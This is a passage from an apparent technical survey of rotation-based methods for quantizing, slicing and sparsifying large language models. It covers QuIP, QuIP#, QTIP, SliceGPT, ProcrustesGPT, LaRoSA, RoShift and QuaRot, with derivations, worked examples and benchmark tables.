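where H^½ has the same eigenvectors as H and the square roots of its eigenvalues. Incoherence enters the proof through the diagonal of H^½. When no eigenvector is concentrated on a few coordinates, no diagonal entry can exceed μ²/n times the trace. The proof uses this limit to construct a carry-over rule that achieves the bound, and LDLQ is at least as good as any such rule. If only k eigenvalues are nonzero, then tr(H^½)² ≤ k·tr(H), so LDLQ's error is at most μ²k/n times that of plain rounding.

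Without incoherence, the eigenvalues of H alone don't guarantee that LDLQ will do better than plain rounding. The paper's Theorem 4 shows that LDLQ's largest error over all matrices with the same eigenvalues as H equals the error of plain rounding. The worst case is a diagonal H, where the inputs are uncorrelated. Changing one weight then cannot offset an error in another, so LDLQ reduces to plain rounding.

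The example matrix has the same eigenvalues as the diagonal matrix with entries 1.9 and 0.1, for which tr(D) = tr(H) = 2. Rotating the diagonal matrix by 45 degrees produces [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]] and lowers tr(D) to 1.19. The eigenvectors then have entries of equal size, so μ = 1 and the bound is 1.44.

W matters for a different reason, which is the range that the grid must cover. Suppose the 2^b levels run from −max|W| to max|W|, so the step is 2·max|W|/(2^b−1). Multiplying LDLQ's average error by the square of the step, and writing max|W| in terms of μ_W, the incoherence parameter of W, gives

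average error = μ_W²·‖W‖_F²·tr(D) / (3n(2^b−1)²).

The error grows with the square of μ_W, so cutting μ_W by a factor of 10 reduces the error by a factor of 100, about as much as adding three bits per weight. Chee and colleagues proved a bound of the same form, up to logarithmic factors, for a modified algorithm that avoids clipping.

Their measurements suggest that this effect on W matters more in practice than the effect on H. Averaged over the layers of OPT-2.7B, tr(D)/tr(H) was 0.384 before incoherence processing and 0.375 after it. In three smaller OPT models, the ratio fell by only about 0.005. The H matrices in these models were evidently already far from the diagonal worst case, so LDLQ could exploit their correlations without a rotation. The theorem gives a guarantee for an arbitrary H, but it does not explain most of the improvement in these models.

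### Fast rotations

Storing a random rotation takes almost no memory, because a program can regenerate it from a seed. But multiplying a vector by an unstructured n×n rotation takes n² operations, as many as multiplying it by a weight matrix of the same size.

QuIP builds each rotation as a Kronecker product of two small ones. For vectors of length n, it factors n into p·q, with both factors near √n, and draws a random p×p and a random q×q rotation. To apply the product, it arranges the vector as a p×q grid, multiplies the grid by one small rotation on the left and the other on the right, and flattens the result. This takes n(p+q) operations, which for n = 4,096 is 32 times fewer than the n² needed for a full rotation matrix. QuIP also shuffles the coordinates at random, which lowered the perplexity of OPT-125M at 2 bits by an average of 74 points over three datasets.

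*QuIP#* (Tseng, Chee and colleagues, 2024) replaced the Kronecker product with the randomized Hadamard transform, which takes even fewer operations, on the order of n·log n. The transform uses only additions and subtractions until the final scaling. The model stores one random sign per row and per column of each weight matrix, which adds less than 0.01 bits per weight.

The guarantee for the transform follows from a short argument. Each entry of a transformed unit vector x is a sum of the terms ±x_i/√n with random signs. The terms tend to cancel, and the probability that the sum exceeds a in absolute value is at most 2·exp(−a²n/2). A matrix of n eigenvectors has n² entries, so the probability that any of them exceeds a is at most 2n²·exp(−a²n/2). Setting this equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for a shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rotated H is incoherent with

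μ_H = √(2·log(2n²/δ)).

For n = 4,096 and δ = 1%, μ_H is 6.6, out of a possible 64. The argument makes no assumption about H, because all the randomness comes from the signs. Applying it to both sides of a weight matrix gives μ_W = 2·log(4mn/δ), which is about 45 for a 4,096×4,096 matrix, out of a possible 4,096. This bound is loose, since a Gaussian matrix of that size typically has a μ_W between 5 and 6. The corresponding bound for QuIP's Kronecker rotations grows with the square of the logarithm and contains unspecified constants.

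Hadamard matrices do not exist for every size. When n is not a power of two, QuIP# combines a power-of-two Hadamard matrix with a small known one. For example, the MLPs of Llama 2 70B have 28,672 hidden coordinates, so it can combine matrices of sizes 1,024 and 28. If no suitable factorization exists, QuIP# can use a Fourier transform with random phases, which works for any even n. On Llama 2 7B at 2 bits, the Fourier transform gave a perplexity of 8.30, against 8.22 for the Hadamard transform.

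### Results at 2 bits

Before QuIP, rounding a language model's weights to 2 bits without retraining usually made the model unusable. The table lists WikiText-2 perplexities from Chee and colleagues for OPT-30B, which scores 9.56 at 16 bits. "Greedy" rounding adjusts one weight at a time to lower the error measure.

| Rounding method | 3 bits, without processing | 3 bits, with | 2 bits, without processing | 2 bits, with |
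|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 1,565 | 9.89 | 41,548 | 12.04 |
| Greedy | 13.63 | 9.92 | 4,817 | 11.59 |
| LDLQ (equivalent to GPTQ) | 10.32 | 9.79 | 71.70 | 11.48 |

At 4 bits, processing made almost no difference to LDLQ (9.59 without it and 9.60 with it). At 2 bits, it mattered far more than the choice of rounding method and made even nearest rounding usable. Because nearest rounding ignores H and cannot benefit from the bound on tr(D), this is further evidence that most of the improvement comes from the more even weights. On Llama 2 70B, 2-bit perplexity was 123.9 with GPTQ and 6.33 with QuIP, compared with 3.32 at 16 bits.

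The rotations account for only part of this improvement, because "incoherence processing" in these experiments includes two further steps. One rescales the columns of W before the rotation. The other clips a few of the largest weights by setting the range of the grid to 2.4 times the root mean square of the weights instead of their maximum. In an ablation on OPT-350M at 3 bits, perplexity averaged over three datasets was 42.28 with rotation alone, 32.62 with rescaling alone, 31.32 with both and 26.36 with all three steps. The narrower range partly depends on rotation, since clipping is safe only if few weights lie far outside the range.

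QuIP was also unreliable on small models. On OPT-2.7B at 2 bits, its WikiText-2 perplexity was 2,998, whereas nearest rounding with the same processing reached 28.98. QuIP generated text more slowly than GPTQ, taking 81 milliseconds per token on OPT-66B compared with 53.

### Codebooks for Gaussian weights

Each rotated weight is a sum of many small terms with random signs, so its distribution is close to Gaussian. Jokar notes that the rotated weights are not strictly independent. The approximation is still good enough to design a quantizer for a Gaussian in advance, instead of fitting one to every matrix.

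QuIP# uses this to round eight weights at a time. Rounding them separately at 2 bits gives 4⁸ = 65,536 possible vectors, which fill an eight-dimensional cube. Gaussian vectors are distributed in a ball and rarely reach the cube's corners, so many of these combinations are rarely used. QuIP# instead takes 65,536 points inside a ball from the E8 lattice, which gives the densest possible packing of equal spheres in eight dimensions. The lattice's symmetry lets the program reconstruct all of them from a one-kilobyte table of 256 entries. A block version of LDLQ carries errors from each group of eight columns to the next. Finally, QuIP# fine-tunes the remaining parameters to bring the quantized model closer to the original.

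*QTIP* (Tseng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea from 8 weights to 256 with trellis coding. A trellis is a network of nodes, each with a numerical value. QTIP uses 65,536 nodes, each with four outgoing edges at 2 bits per weight. A walk through the network encodes a sequence of weights, with each visited node's value replacing one weight. The model stores only which of the four edges the walk takes at each step. This needs 2 bits per weight, but each weight can still take any of thousands of values. The standard Viterbi algorithm finds the best walk in time proportional to its length. A lookup table for all the nodes would be too large for fast memory, so QTIP computes node values from the stored bits in a few instructions, using at most a small table.

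For independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1, the lowest possible mean squared error at 2 bits per number is 0.063. The best method that rounds each number separately reaches 0.118, the E8 codebook reaches 0.089, and QTIP reaches 0.069.

The next table shows how much each step contributed on Llama 2 at 2 bits, again as WikiText-2 perplexity.

| Method | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 5.12 | 4.57 | 3.12 |
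| QuIP | – | 13.5 | 5.90 |
| QuIP#, Hadamard transform only | 11.2 | 7.04 | 4.58 |
| QuIP#, with E8 codebook | 8.22 | 6.06 | 4.16 |
| QuIP#, with codebook and fine-tuning | 6.19 | 5.35 | 3.91 |
| QTIP, with fine-tuning | 5.86 | 5.11 | 3.70 |

Tseng and colleagues attribute the difference between QuIP and the simplest version of QuIP# to the Hadamard transform. But they took the QuIP figures from another paper, so the comparison may not be fully controlled. QuIP# runs about twice as fast as QuIP, and QTIP is as fast as QuIP#.

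Later models were harder to compress. Quantizing the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 2 bits with QTIP raised its perplexity from 2.59 to 4.97. Its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, fell from 86.9% to 35.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, however, lost only 3 points on the same test.

### Work from 2026

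QuIP's error measure weights errors in all of a layer's outputs equally, although some outputs affect the model's predictions much more than others. *KRONQ* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a matrix H_G that measures how strongly the training loss responds to each output. H_G is the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The new error measure is tr(H_G(Ŵ−W)H(Ŵ−W)ᵀ), which equals QuIP's when H_G is the identity matrix.

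H_G was strongly aligned with the coordinates, so basis alignment appears in the gradients as well as in the activations. In some layers of Llama 2 7B, the largest entry of a unit-length eigenvector was as high as 0.99, so the eigenvector pointed almost exactly along a single output coordinate. After rotation, the largest entry was below 0.10 in every layer.

QuIP and QuIP# already rotate the output side of each weight matrix. KronQ also rescales the outputs based on H_G. H_G cancels out of the column-by-column rounding rule, so rounding takes no more compute than before.

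When each weight was rounded separately to 2 bits, KronQ reached a perplexity of 8.19 on Llama 2 7B, compared with 12.30 for QuIP# without its codebook and fine-tuning. On Llama 2 70B, QuIP# did better, with 4.87 compared with KronQ's 5.14. Much of KronQ's advantage on the 7B model comes from a correction for errors accumulated in earlier layers, which Lee and colleagues took from previous work. Without it, KronQ's perplexity rises to 10.18. They also calibrated on WikiText-2, the dataset they used for testing, which may favor their method somewhat.

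Their ablation tests the two sides of the rotation separately. On Llama 2 7B, processing only the input side gave 8.46, processing only the output side gave 180.43, and processing both gave 8.19. The unevenness that ruins 2-bit rounding in this model therefore lies mainly along the input coordinates. On Llama 3 8B, the results were much closer, at 12.56 for the input side and 14.55 for the output side.

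Other recent work tries to avoid rotation. *CurveTQ* (2026) keeps the trellis but leaves the weights in their original coordinates, and its search for the best walk accounts for how much each weight's error matters. *XOR-Trellis* (2026) also quantizes in the original coordinates, which removes the Hadamard transforms that QuIP# and QTIP compute every time the model runs.

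## SliceGPT: rotate to principal components, then delete coordinates

While QuIP rotates weights to make them easier to round, SliceGPT, the method for which Ashkboos and colleagues proved the invariance theorem, rotates the residual stream so that it can delete some coordinates. The rotation moves most of the stream's variation into the first coordinates, and SliceGPT then cuts the last ones out of every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. At 25% slicing, the stream of Llama 2 7B shrinks from 4,096 coordinates to 3,072.

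SliceGPT produces smaller dense matrices, so existing software runs them faster without modification. Many other pruning methods set scattered weights to zero, which saves time only on chips that support that pattern of zeros.

### The algorithm

SliceGPT starts from a model with RMSNorm and folded gains, and converts LayerNorm models to that form first. It also needs calibration text, 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens in the main experiments. It then works through the blocks in order:

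1. Run the calibration text through the model up to the block's normalization layer and collect the outputs. Let X_i be the matrix for sequence i, with one row per token.
2. Compute C = ΣX_iᵀX_i, summing over all sequences. Up to a constant factor, this d×d matrix is the H of the QuIP section.
3. Find the eigenvectors of C, sort them by decreasing eigenvalue, and use them as the columns of the rotation Q.
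4. Multiply the adjacent weight matrices by Q or Qᵀ, as in the invariance theorem.
5. Delete the last coordinates from all of these matrices.
6. Run the calibration text through the modified model to get the inputs for the next block, and repeat.

Steps 2 and 3 are principal component analysis (PCA) without subtracting the mean. Each eigenvalue is the sum of the squares of one rotated coordinate over all calibration tokens. No other k directions would preserve more of the vectors' total squared length than the k that the method keeps. Normalization gives every token's vector the same length, so a few tokens with massive activations cannot dominate C just because of their size.

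| Part of the model | After rotation | What SliceGPT deletes |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | EQ | last columns |
| Reader | QᵀW_in | last rows |
| Writer | W_outQ | last columns |
| Writer's bias | b_outQ | last entries |
| Output head | QᵀW_head | last rows |

The blocks keep all their attention heads and MLP neurons, because only the stream becomes narrower.

Steps 1 to 4 are exact, and the loss comes from step 5. In practice, computing the rotation also requires accurate arithmetic. With 128 calibration sequences and 25% slicing, Llama 2 70B had a perplexity of 4.89 when Ashkboos and colleagues computed the eigenvectors in double precision and 7.01 when they used single precision.

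### A two-coordinate example

Suppose the calibration text has two tokens with the stream vectors (2.2, 4.6) and (3.8, 3.4). To keep the numbers simple, the example leaves out normalization. Then

C = [[19.28, 23.04], [23.04, 32.72]].

Its eigenvectors are (0.6, 0.8), with eigenvalue 50, and (−0.8, 0.6), with eigenvalue 2. Using them as the columns of Q turns the two vectors into (5, 1) and (5, −1) without losing any information.

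Deleting the second coordinate leaves 5 for both tokens. This removes 2 of the total squared length of 52, or about 4%. Without the rotation, the smallest loss would come from deleting the first original coordinate, which would remove 19.28, or 37%.

How much the deletion changes the model's computation depends on the weights that read the stream. Weights of (1, 2) give 11.4 for the first token and 10.6 for the second. The rotation turns these weights into (2.2, 0.4), and the deletion leaves only 2.2, so both tokens now give 11, an error of 0.4 each. The two tokens are now identical in the stream, but these weights already gave nearly the same output for both.

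### One rotation per block

Ashkboos and colleagues first planned to use a single rotation for the whole network, but they found that "the signals at different blocks of the network were not aligned", meaning that the signal can vary little along a direction at one depth and a lot along the same direction at another. They therefore compute a separate rotation Q_ℓ for each block.

As a result, the skip path around block ℓ needs an extra matrix, Q_ℓ₋₁ᵀQ_ℓ, which converts the stream from one rotation to the next. This step is also exact. SliceGPT then deletes the last rows and columns of this matrix. Later blocks cannot recover the deleted part of the stream, although they can write new content in the same directions.

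*La RoSA* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether separate rotations are needed in a related method, described later in this section, that skips small coordinates token by token. With half of the activations skipped, Llama 3 8B had a perplexity of 7.71 without rotation and a slightly worse 7.76 with one PCA rotation shared by all layers. Using a different rotation for each layer lowered it to 7.22, and using separate rotations for the attention and MLP blocks lowered it only to 7.21.

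The extra matrices take up much of the space that slicing saves. Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba (2025), in *ProcrustesGPT*, found that 25% slicing removes only 16% of the parameters of Llama 2 7B. The model has 64 blocks, each with a new 3,072×3,072 matrix. Together these matrices hold about 600 million numbers, or 9% of the original model, which matches the difference. By the same arithmetic, slicing 10% would make the model about 3% larger, and only slicing more than about 12% would make it smaller.

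These matrices are also hard to quantize. In *RoShift*, Song, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested a model with such matrices and a perplexity of 4.99. Quantizing its ordinary weights to 4 bits while keeping the extra matrices at 16 bits raised perplexity to 5.38. Quantizing the extra matrices to 4 bits as well raised it to 392.60. A likely reason is that everything earlier blocks have written passes through each of these matrices, so their rounding errors affect the whole stream and accumulate with depth.

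### Perplexity, accuracy and speed

The next table shows WikiText-2 perplexities from Ashkboos and colleagues (2024). The last column gives results for SparseGPT, an earlier method, set to zero two of every four weights so that recent Nvidia chips can skip them.

| Model | Original | 10% sliced | 25% sliced | 30% sliced | SparseGPT 2:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 10.85 | 10.92 | 11.90 | 12.51 | 13.00 |
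| OPT 66B | 9.33 | 9.43 | 9.68 | 9.85 | 10.22 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.47 | 5.89 | 7.24 | 8.12 | 8.69 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4.88 | 5.21 | 6.30 | 6.99 | 7.07 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.32 | 3.69 | 4.60 | 5.05 | 4.98 |

Large models lose less than small ones, and OPT models lose less than Llama 2 models. Ashkboos and colleagues attribute the second difference to the eigenvalues of C, which are more even in Llama 2, so fewer directions can be deleted with little loss. SparseGPT removes half of the weights, so comparing it with SliceGPT is fair only on speed. On an A100 chip, SliceGPT at 25% slicing and SparseGPT both made the matrix multiplications of Llama 2 70B run 1.32 times as fast. For the 7B model, they ran 1.48 times as fast with SparseGPT and 1.33 times as fast with SliceGPT.

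The researchers also measured average zero-shot accuracy (with no examples in the prompt) on five multiple-choice tasks. They calibrated on either WikiText-2, a set of encyclopedia articles, or Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers. Some models were then briefly trained again (recovery fine-tuning) on about 1,000 sequences of WikiText-2 or 5,000 of Alpaca. For Llama 2 13B, this took 44 minutes on one H100 chip. All sliced models in the table have lost 25% of their stream coordinates.

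| Model | Original | WikiText-2 | WikiText-2, fine-tuned | Alpaca | Alpaca, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 69.0 | 55.5 | 56.2 | 60.9 | 63.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 71.8 | 58.9 | 61.8 | 65.4 | 68.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 76.6 | 69.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 | 75.6 |
| Phi-2 (2.8B) | 72.2 | 54.5 | 55.2 | 62.5 | 65.2 |
| OPT 66B | 66.2 | 65.2 | – | 65.3 | – |

The paper's headline figures are its best cases, and they come from calibrating on Alpaca, which Ashkboos and colleagues say resembles the test tasks. With 25% slicing, the paper reports that OPT 66B keeps 99% of its accuracy, Llama 2 70B keeps 96% and Phi-2 keeps 87%. Fine-tuning raises the last two to 99% and 90%, but an extensive search by Ashkboos and colleagues found no fine-tuning settings that helped the OPT models. With calibration on WikiText-2 and no fine-tuning, Llama 2 70B keeps 91% and Llama 2 7B keeps 80%. Random guessing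 would score about 35% on these tasks, so percentages of the original score understate the loss.

Before slicing, Llama 2 70B took 125 milliseconds to generate a token on four A100 chips. After slicing, it took 110 milliseconds on three. Total chip time per token fell by a third, mostly because the model needed one fewer chip. The test software did not spread the work efficiently over several chips, and the paper acknowledges that better software would help the original model more than the sliced one. On H100 chips, 25% slicing raised maximum throughput by 55% for Llama 2 70B but only 6% for Llama 2 13B.

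### Deleting coordinates without a rotation

Ashkboos and colleagues intended to use a simpler method as their baseline, which skips the rotation and deletes the coordinates with the smallest norm. They dropped it because perplexity on WikiText-2 rose into the thousands after they had pruned "just a few columns". When SliceGPT rotates first and then deletes 1,024 coordinates of Llama 2 7B, perplexity rises from 5.47 to 7.24. The rotated and unrotated models compute the same function before the deletion, so the number of coordinates that a model can lose depends heavily on the basis and on how one chooses them.

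It is hard to tell how much each factor matters because the comparison changes both. The baseline ranks coordinates by norm in the original basis, while SliceGPT ranks them by how much the activations vary in a new basis. The paper describes the baseline in one sentence and does not specify which models it covers. Deleting the coordinates with the smallest activations in the original basis would have separated the two factors.

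The choice of coordinates probably matters a great deal, since zeroing a few random ones did almost no harm in the experiment by Dettmers and colleagues. If the models behaved similarly, the smallest-norm rule must have picked unusually important coordinates. If the norms were those of the weights, outlier dimensions may have small weights in the matrices that read them, because a very large activation needs only a small weight to have an effect. The rule would then delete the coordinates whose loss does the most harm. To our knowledge, nobody has tested this explanation.

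### Smaller models and calibration text

Ashkboos and colleagues acknowledge that for models of up to 13 billion parameters, a smaller model trained in the normal way is better than a larger one sliced to a similar size. At 25% slicing, Llama 2 13B still has about 11 billion parameters, yet its perplexity is 6.30, compared with 5.47 for the unsliced 7B model. Even after fine-tuning on Alpaca, the sliced model scores 68.2% on the five tasks, just below the 7B model's 69.0%.

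The 70B model has the same problem at higher slicing levels. With 30% of its coordinates deleted, it has 51.6 billion parameters and a perplexity of 5.05, slightly worse than the unsliced 13B model's 4.88. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, though, its task accuracy is higher than the 13B model's (74.3% compared with 71.8%). At 50% slicing, it fits on one H100 instead of two and produces 3.75 times as many tokens per chip, but its perplexity of 8.86 is worse than the unsliced 7B model's. Slicing large models is therefore most useful when no well-trained model of the desired size exists.

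Calibration text affects the results even more than the accuracy table suggests. The perplexities reported in 2024 come from models calibrated on the training split of the test dataset. Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 6.64 at 20% slicing. When Thrash and colleagues ran SliceGPT on the same model using FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, for calibration, perplexity on the same test was 14.68. Slicing permanently removes directions along which activations hardly vary on the calibration text, even if those directions matter for other text.

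No single calibration text is best on every measure. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B at 30% slicing, switching from FineWeb-Edu to RedPajama, a broader web collection, improved perplexity from 57.17 to 36.77 but reduced average accuracy on seven tasks from 47.4% to 43.2%.

### Low variance can still matter

SliceGPT deletes the directions along which the stream varies least, but these may not be the directions that least affect the output. In the example above, a reader with weights (−4, 3) gives 5 for the first token and −5 for the second. After the rotation its weights are (0, 5), so it depends entirely on the coordinate that SliceGPT deletes. Its output becomes 0 for both tokens, though the deletion removes only 4% of the squared length.

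A short calculation shows what the criterion leaves out. Let r_j be row j of the rotated reader QᵀW_in, and λ_j the eigenvalue for coordinate j. Deleting a set of coordinates changes the reader's output for a token by the sum of z_j·r_j over that set, where z_j is the token's value in coordinate j. PCA makes the z_j uncorrelated over the calibration text, so the cross terms cancel. Ignoring the small change in normalization, the total squared error is

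Σ λ_j·‖r_j‖², summed over the deleted coordinates.

SliceGPT minimizes the sum of the λ_j without accounting for the ‖r_j‖². For the two readers in the example, the formula gives 2 × 0.4² = 0.32 and 2 × 5² = 50.

In real models, the reading weights do not shrink as fast as the variance. Song and colleagues applied PCA to Llama 3.1 8B and averaged the results over its query, key, value and gate matrices. The higher-variance half of the coordinates held 84% of the variance but only 58% of the squared weights.

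An experiment in the SliceGPT paper supports the same conclusion. Ashkboos and colleagues deleted a fixed share of the variance at each block instead of slicing every block equally, while keeping total slicing near 25%. This improved the perplexity of OPT 13B from 11.04 to 10.76 but worsened that of Llama 2 7B from 6.84 to 7.63. Losing the same share of variance evidently does more damage in some blocks of Llama 2 than in others.

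### ProcrustesGPT: fitting the weights to a compact form

ProcrustesGPT, from Grishina and colleagues, keeps all the stream's coordinates and uses rotations to make the weight matrices easier to compress. It replaces each matrix with one that takes fewer numbers to store, such as a sum of Kronecker products. A Kronecker product of A and B is a large matrix made of copies of B, each multiplied by one entry of A. Trained weights seldom fit this form well, but rotating the stream in different ways gives many equivalent versions of the weights, some of which fit better.

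For each writer and the reader that follows it, the method looks for a rotation Q and two compact matrices Ŵ_out and Ŵ_in that minimize

‖X_out(W_outQ − Ŵ_out)‖² + λ‖X_in(W_in − QŴ_in)‖².

X_out and X_in are the calibration inputs to the writer and the reader. The first term is the error in what the block writes to the stream, and the second is the error in what the next block reads. The method alternates between finding the best compact matrices with Q fixed and finding the best Q with those matrices fixed. Finding the best Q is a version of the orthogonal Procrustes problem, where the goal is to find the rotation that brings one matrix closest to another.

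Grishina and colleagues proved that SliceGPT's rotation solves this problem in the special case where λ = 0 and the compact form is a matrix whose last columns are zero. Setting λ to 0 drops the reader's error, which the formula above also omits.

The next table compares the two methods using 128 calibration sequences from WikiText-2. The share of parameters removed and the perplexity are both measured with the extra skip-path matrices included. Accuracy is the average over the same five tasks as before.

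| Model | Method | Parameters removed | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Original | – | 5.47 | 69.0 |
| | SliceGPT | 16.0% | 7.60 | 54.6 |
| | ProcrustesGPT | 15.0% | 6.54 | 64.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | Original | – | 4.88 | 71.8 |
| | SliceGPT | 15.9% | 6.60 | 58.9 |
| | ProcrustesGPT | 14.9% | 5.71 | 68.1 |
| OPT 13B | Original | – | 10.13 | 61.9 |
| | SliceGPT | 16.0% | 11.12 | 59.1 |
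| | ProcrustesGPT | 15.0% | 10.67 | 61.7 |

On Llama 2 7B, ProcrustesGPT avoids about 70% of the accuracy loss. This result depends on the calibration activations, X_out and X_in. When the method fitted only the weights, perplexity was 11.98 instead of 6.54. The accuracy comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from counting the reader's error, because ProcrustesGPT also uses a more flexible form of matrix and leaves the attention blocks' value matrices uncompressed.

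It has an advantage only under mild compression. When it removed 36% of Llama 2 7B's parameters, perplexity was 19.55 with Kronecker products and 14.20 with another compact form. The pruning method DISP-LLM reached 10.92 at about the same size.

### Output-aware pruning: variance times sensitivity

The method of Thrash and colleagues keeps SliceGPT's procedure and changes only the choice of directions, so it tests that choice more cleanly. It measures damage by how far the pruned model's predictions are from the original's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a small change δ in a token's stream vector, the divergence is approximately ½δᵀSδ, where the matrix S describes how sensitive the predictions are to changes in each direction. There is no linear term because the divergence is at its minimum, zero, when δ = 0.

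Removing a direction u from a vector x changes it by −(u·x)u, which costs about ½(u·x)²·(uᵀSu). Averaging over tokens, with one S for all of them, gives

½(uᵀCu)(uᵀSu),

where C is now an average instead of a sum. The cost of deleting a direction is therefore its variance times its sensitivity. For several directions, the columns of a matrix U, the method minimizes tr(UᵀCU·UᵀSU). If the predictions were equally sensitive in all directions, S would be a multiple of the identity matrix and the criterion would be the same as SliceGPT's.

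Minimizing a product of this kind is harder than PCA. For a single direction, Thrash and colleagues use the fact that the minimum of τa + b/τ over positive τ is 2√(ab). Once the right τ is known, the best direction is therefore the eigenvector of τC + S/τ with the smallest eigenvalue. For many directions, the same approach minimizes only an upper bound on the objective. The method tries five values of τ and keeps the set of directions with the lowest actual objective. For Llama 3.1 8B, this lengthened calibration from 63 to 74 minutes. The approximation loses little accuracy, since a further 10,000 optimization steps per block improved the average by at most 0.6 points.

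The new criterion gave lower perplexity than SliceGPT for every model and slicing level in the main comparison. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B at 30% slicing, perplexity fell from 57.17 to 30.14 (11.76 for the original model), and average accuracy rose from 47.4% to 49.4% (60.6% for the original). For Phi-3 Medium at 25% slicing, perplexity fell from 13.56 to 10.27, and accuracy rose from 65.2% to 67.6% (73.0% for the original). On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B at 30% slicing rose from 52.8% to 55.1%, still far below the original model's 85.3%.

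The new criterion recovered about 15% of the accuracy that SliceGPT lost on the 3B model and about 31% on Phi-3 Medium, which confirms that variance alone is an imperfect guide to which directions to delete. But most of the loss at these slicing levels seems to come from deleting so many directions, at least when the same directions are deleted for every token.

### Skipping coordinates instead of deleting them

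Activation sparsity avoids this last restriction by choosing different coordinates for each token. Before a matrix multiplication, it sets the smallest activations to zero, so the chip does not have to load the weights that would multiply them. This saves time but not memory, because the model keeps all its weights so that the next token can use coordinates this one did not.

LaRoSA, the method of Liu and colleagues mentioned above, does this in the PCA basis. It rotates the stream at each layer as SliceGPT does, then keeps a fixed number of the largest coordinates for each token. Skipping 40% of all activations raised the perplexity of Llama 2 7B only from 5.47 to 5.64 and made the model run 1.30 times as fast. The choice of calibration text had little effect, since with 50% skipped, perplexity was 5.87 using WikiText-2 and 5.94 using Alpaca. The residual stream stays complete, so later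 blocks can still use coordinates that an earlier block skipped.

The rotation accounts for only a small part of this success. At 50%, the selection method had a perplexity of 5.87 with the rotation and 6.02 without it. Before any skipping, the extra skip-path matrices and the selection step slowed the model by 12% on an A100.

Researchers disagree about whether the PCA basis helps here. Liu and colleagues found LaRoSA more accurate than TEAL, which zeroes small activations in the original coordinates. Song and colleagues found the reverse. With 50% of the computation skipped, average accuracy over five models was 58.7% for LaRoSA and 60.9% for TEAL, compared with 64.1% for the original models. Differences in setup could explain some of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues made TEAL skip activations for every token of the prompt, although its developers exempt the first 1%. In the tests by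 Song and colleagues, TEAL skipped slightly less than its target.

Song and colleagues argue that the problem is again that PCA ignores the weights. Their method, RoShift, looks for directions q with large values of (qᵀCq)(qᵀMq), where C is the covariance of the activations and M = WWᵀ describes the weights applied to them. Output-aware pruning uses the same kind of product, but its second factor accounts for the whole model rather than only the weights applied directly to the activations. On Llama 3.1 8B with half of the activations skipped, the error in the outputs of these weight matrices was 2.11% without a rotation, 1.33% with PCA and 0.70% with RoShift.

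The gains in accuracy were smaller. In a separate test on the same model, a rotation based on activations alone raised average accuracy from 52.4% to 53.2% at 50% sparsity but lowered it from 41.3% to 39.4% at 60%. With a selection rule that also uses the weights, the new rotation raised accuracy from 53.0% to 54.3% at 50% sparsity and from 42.6% to 44.9% at 60%. RoShift also shifts the MLP's activations so that more of them are close to zero. This shift helped much more, reaching 53.3% at 60% sparsity without any rotation.

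WINA, another method of this kind, instead rotates to predict the error from skipping coordinates more accurately. It scores each coordinate by the size of its activation times the norm of its weights, but when a model skips many coordinates at once, their errors can reinforce or cancel each other. Agarwalla and Lin (2026) explain in *TopK-Guided* that WINA computes its rotation from the singular vectors of a weight matrix, which makes the weight vectors of different coordinates perpendicular. The total squared error is then the sum of the coordinates' squared errors, so the scores predict it exactly for that matrix. With 70% of activations skipped, WINA had a perplexity of 10.72 on Llama 2 7B, compared with 15.85 for TEAL. Varying the number of skipped coordinates by token and block lowered WINA's perplexity to 10.15.

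## QuaRot: random Hadamard rotations for 4-bit inference

QuaRot, from Ashkboos and colleagues, combines two earlier results. SliceGPT's theorem shows that one rotation can be applied throughout a network without changing its output, and the analysis behind QuIP and QuIP# explains why random rotations make numbers easier to round. QuaRot merges a randomized Hadamard rotation of the residual stream into the weights, then adds smaller rotations inside the attention and MLP blocks. The weights, activations and attention cache can then all use 4 bits, and no coordinate has to stay at higher precision.

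### Rotating activations as well as weights

QuIP and QuIP# leave the activations at 16 bits, so they save memory but don't make the multiplications faster. The smaller weights speed up text generation for a few users at a time, when loading the weights takes most of the time. They help much less when the model processes a long prompt (the prefill stage), because multiplications then take most of the time, and speeding them up requires low-precision activations as well.

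QuIP uses a separate pair of rotations for each weight matrix, so a Llama 2 layer, which has seven, needs 14 transforms per token. QuaRot's main rotation instead applies to the whole residual stream, from the embedding to the output head. Every matrix that reads the stream receives an input whose large values are already spread out, so the chip can round it directly to 4 bits. Ashkboos and colleagues count only 1½ online transforms per layer, where the half is a partial transform across attention heads. Their count evidently leaves out the rotations of queries and keys.

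The rotation still helps weight quantization after it is merged into the weights. With only the weights of Llama 2 7B quantized to 4 bits, QuaRot lowered GPTQ's perplexity from 8.25 to 5.60. At 2 bits on the 70B model, it lowered perplexity from 25.30 to 5.60.

### One layer, step by step

The table covers one layer of Llama 2 7B. The residual stream has 4,096 coordinates, and the layer has 32 attention heads of 128 coordinates each and an MLP with 11,008 hidden neurons. As before, vectors are rows, γ is the vector of gains, and H_n is an n × n Hadamard matrix divided by √n. W_v and W_o are the value and output matrices of the attention block, and W_down is the MLP's output matrix, or down-projection. The last column gives the number of additions and subtractions per token.

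| What QuaRot rotates | Factor that rotates | Factor that cancels it | Run-time cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Q, merged into the writers (WQ) | Qᵀ, merged into the readers (Qᵀ·diag(γ)·W) | none |
| Values, within each head | H₁₂₈, merged into W_v | H₁₂₈ᵀ, merged into W_o | none |
| Attention output, across heads | H₃₂ ⊗ I, online | (H₃₂ ⊗ I)ᵀ, merged into W_o | about 20,000 |
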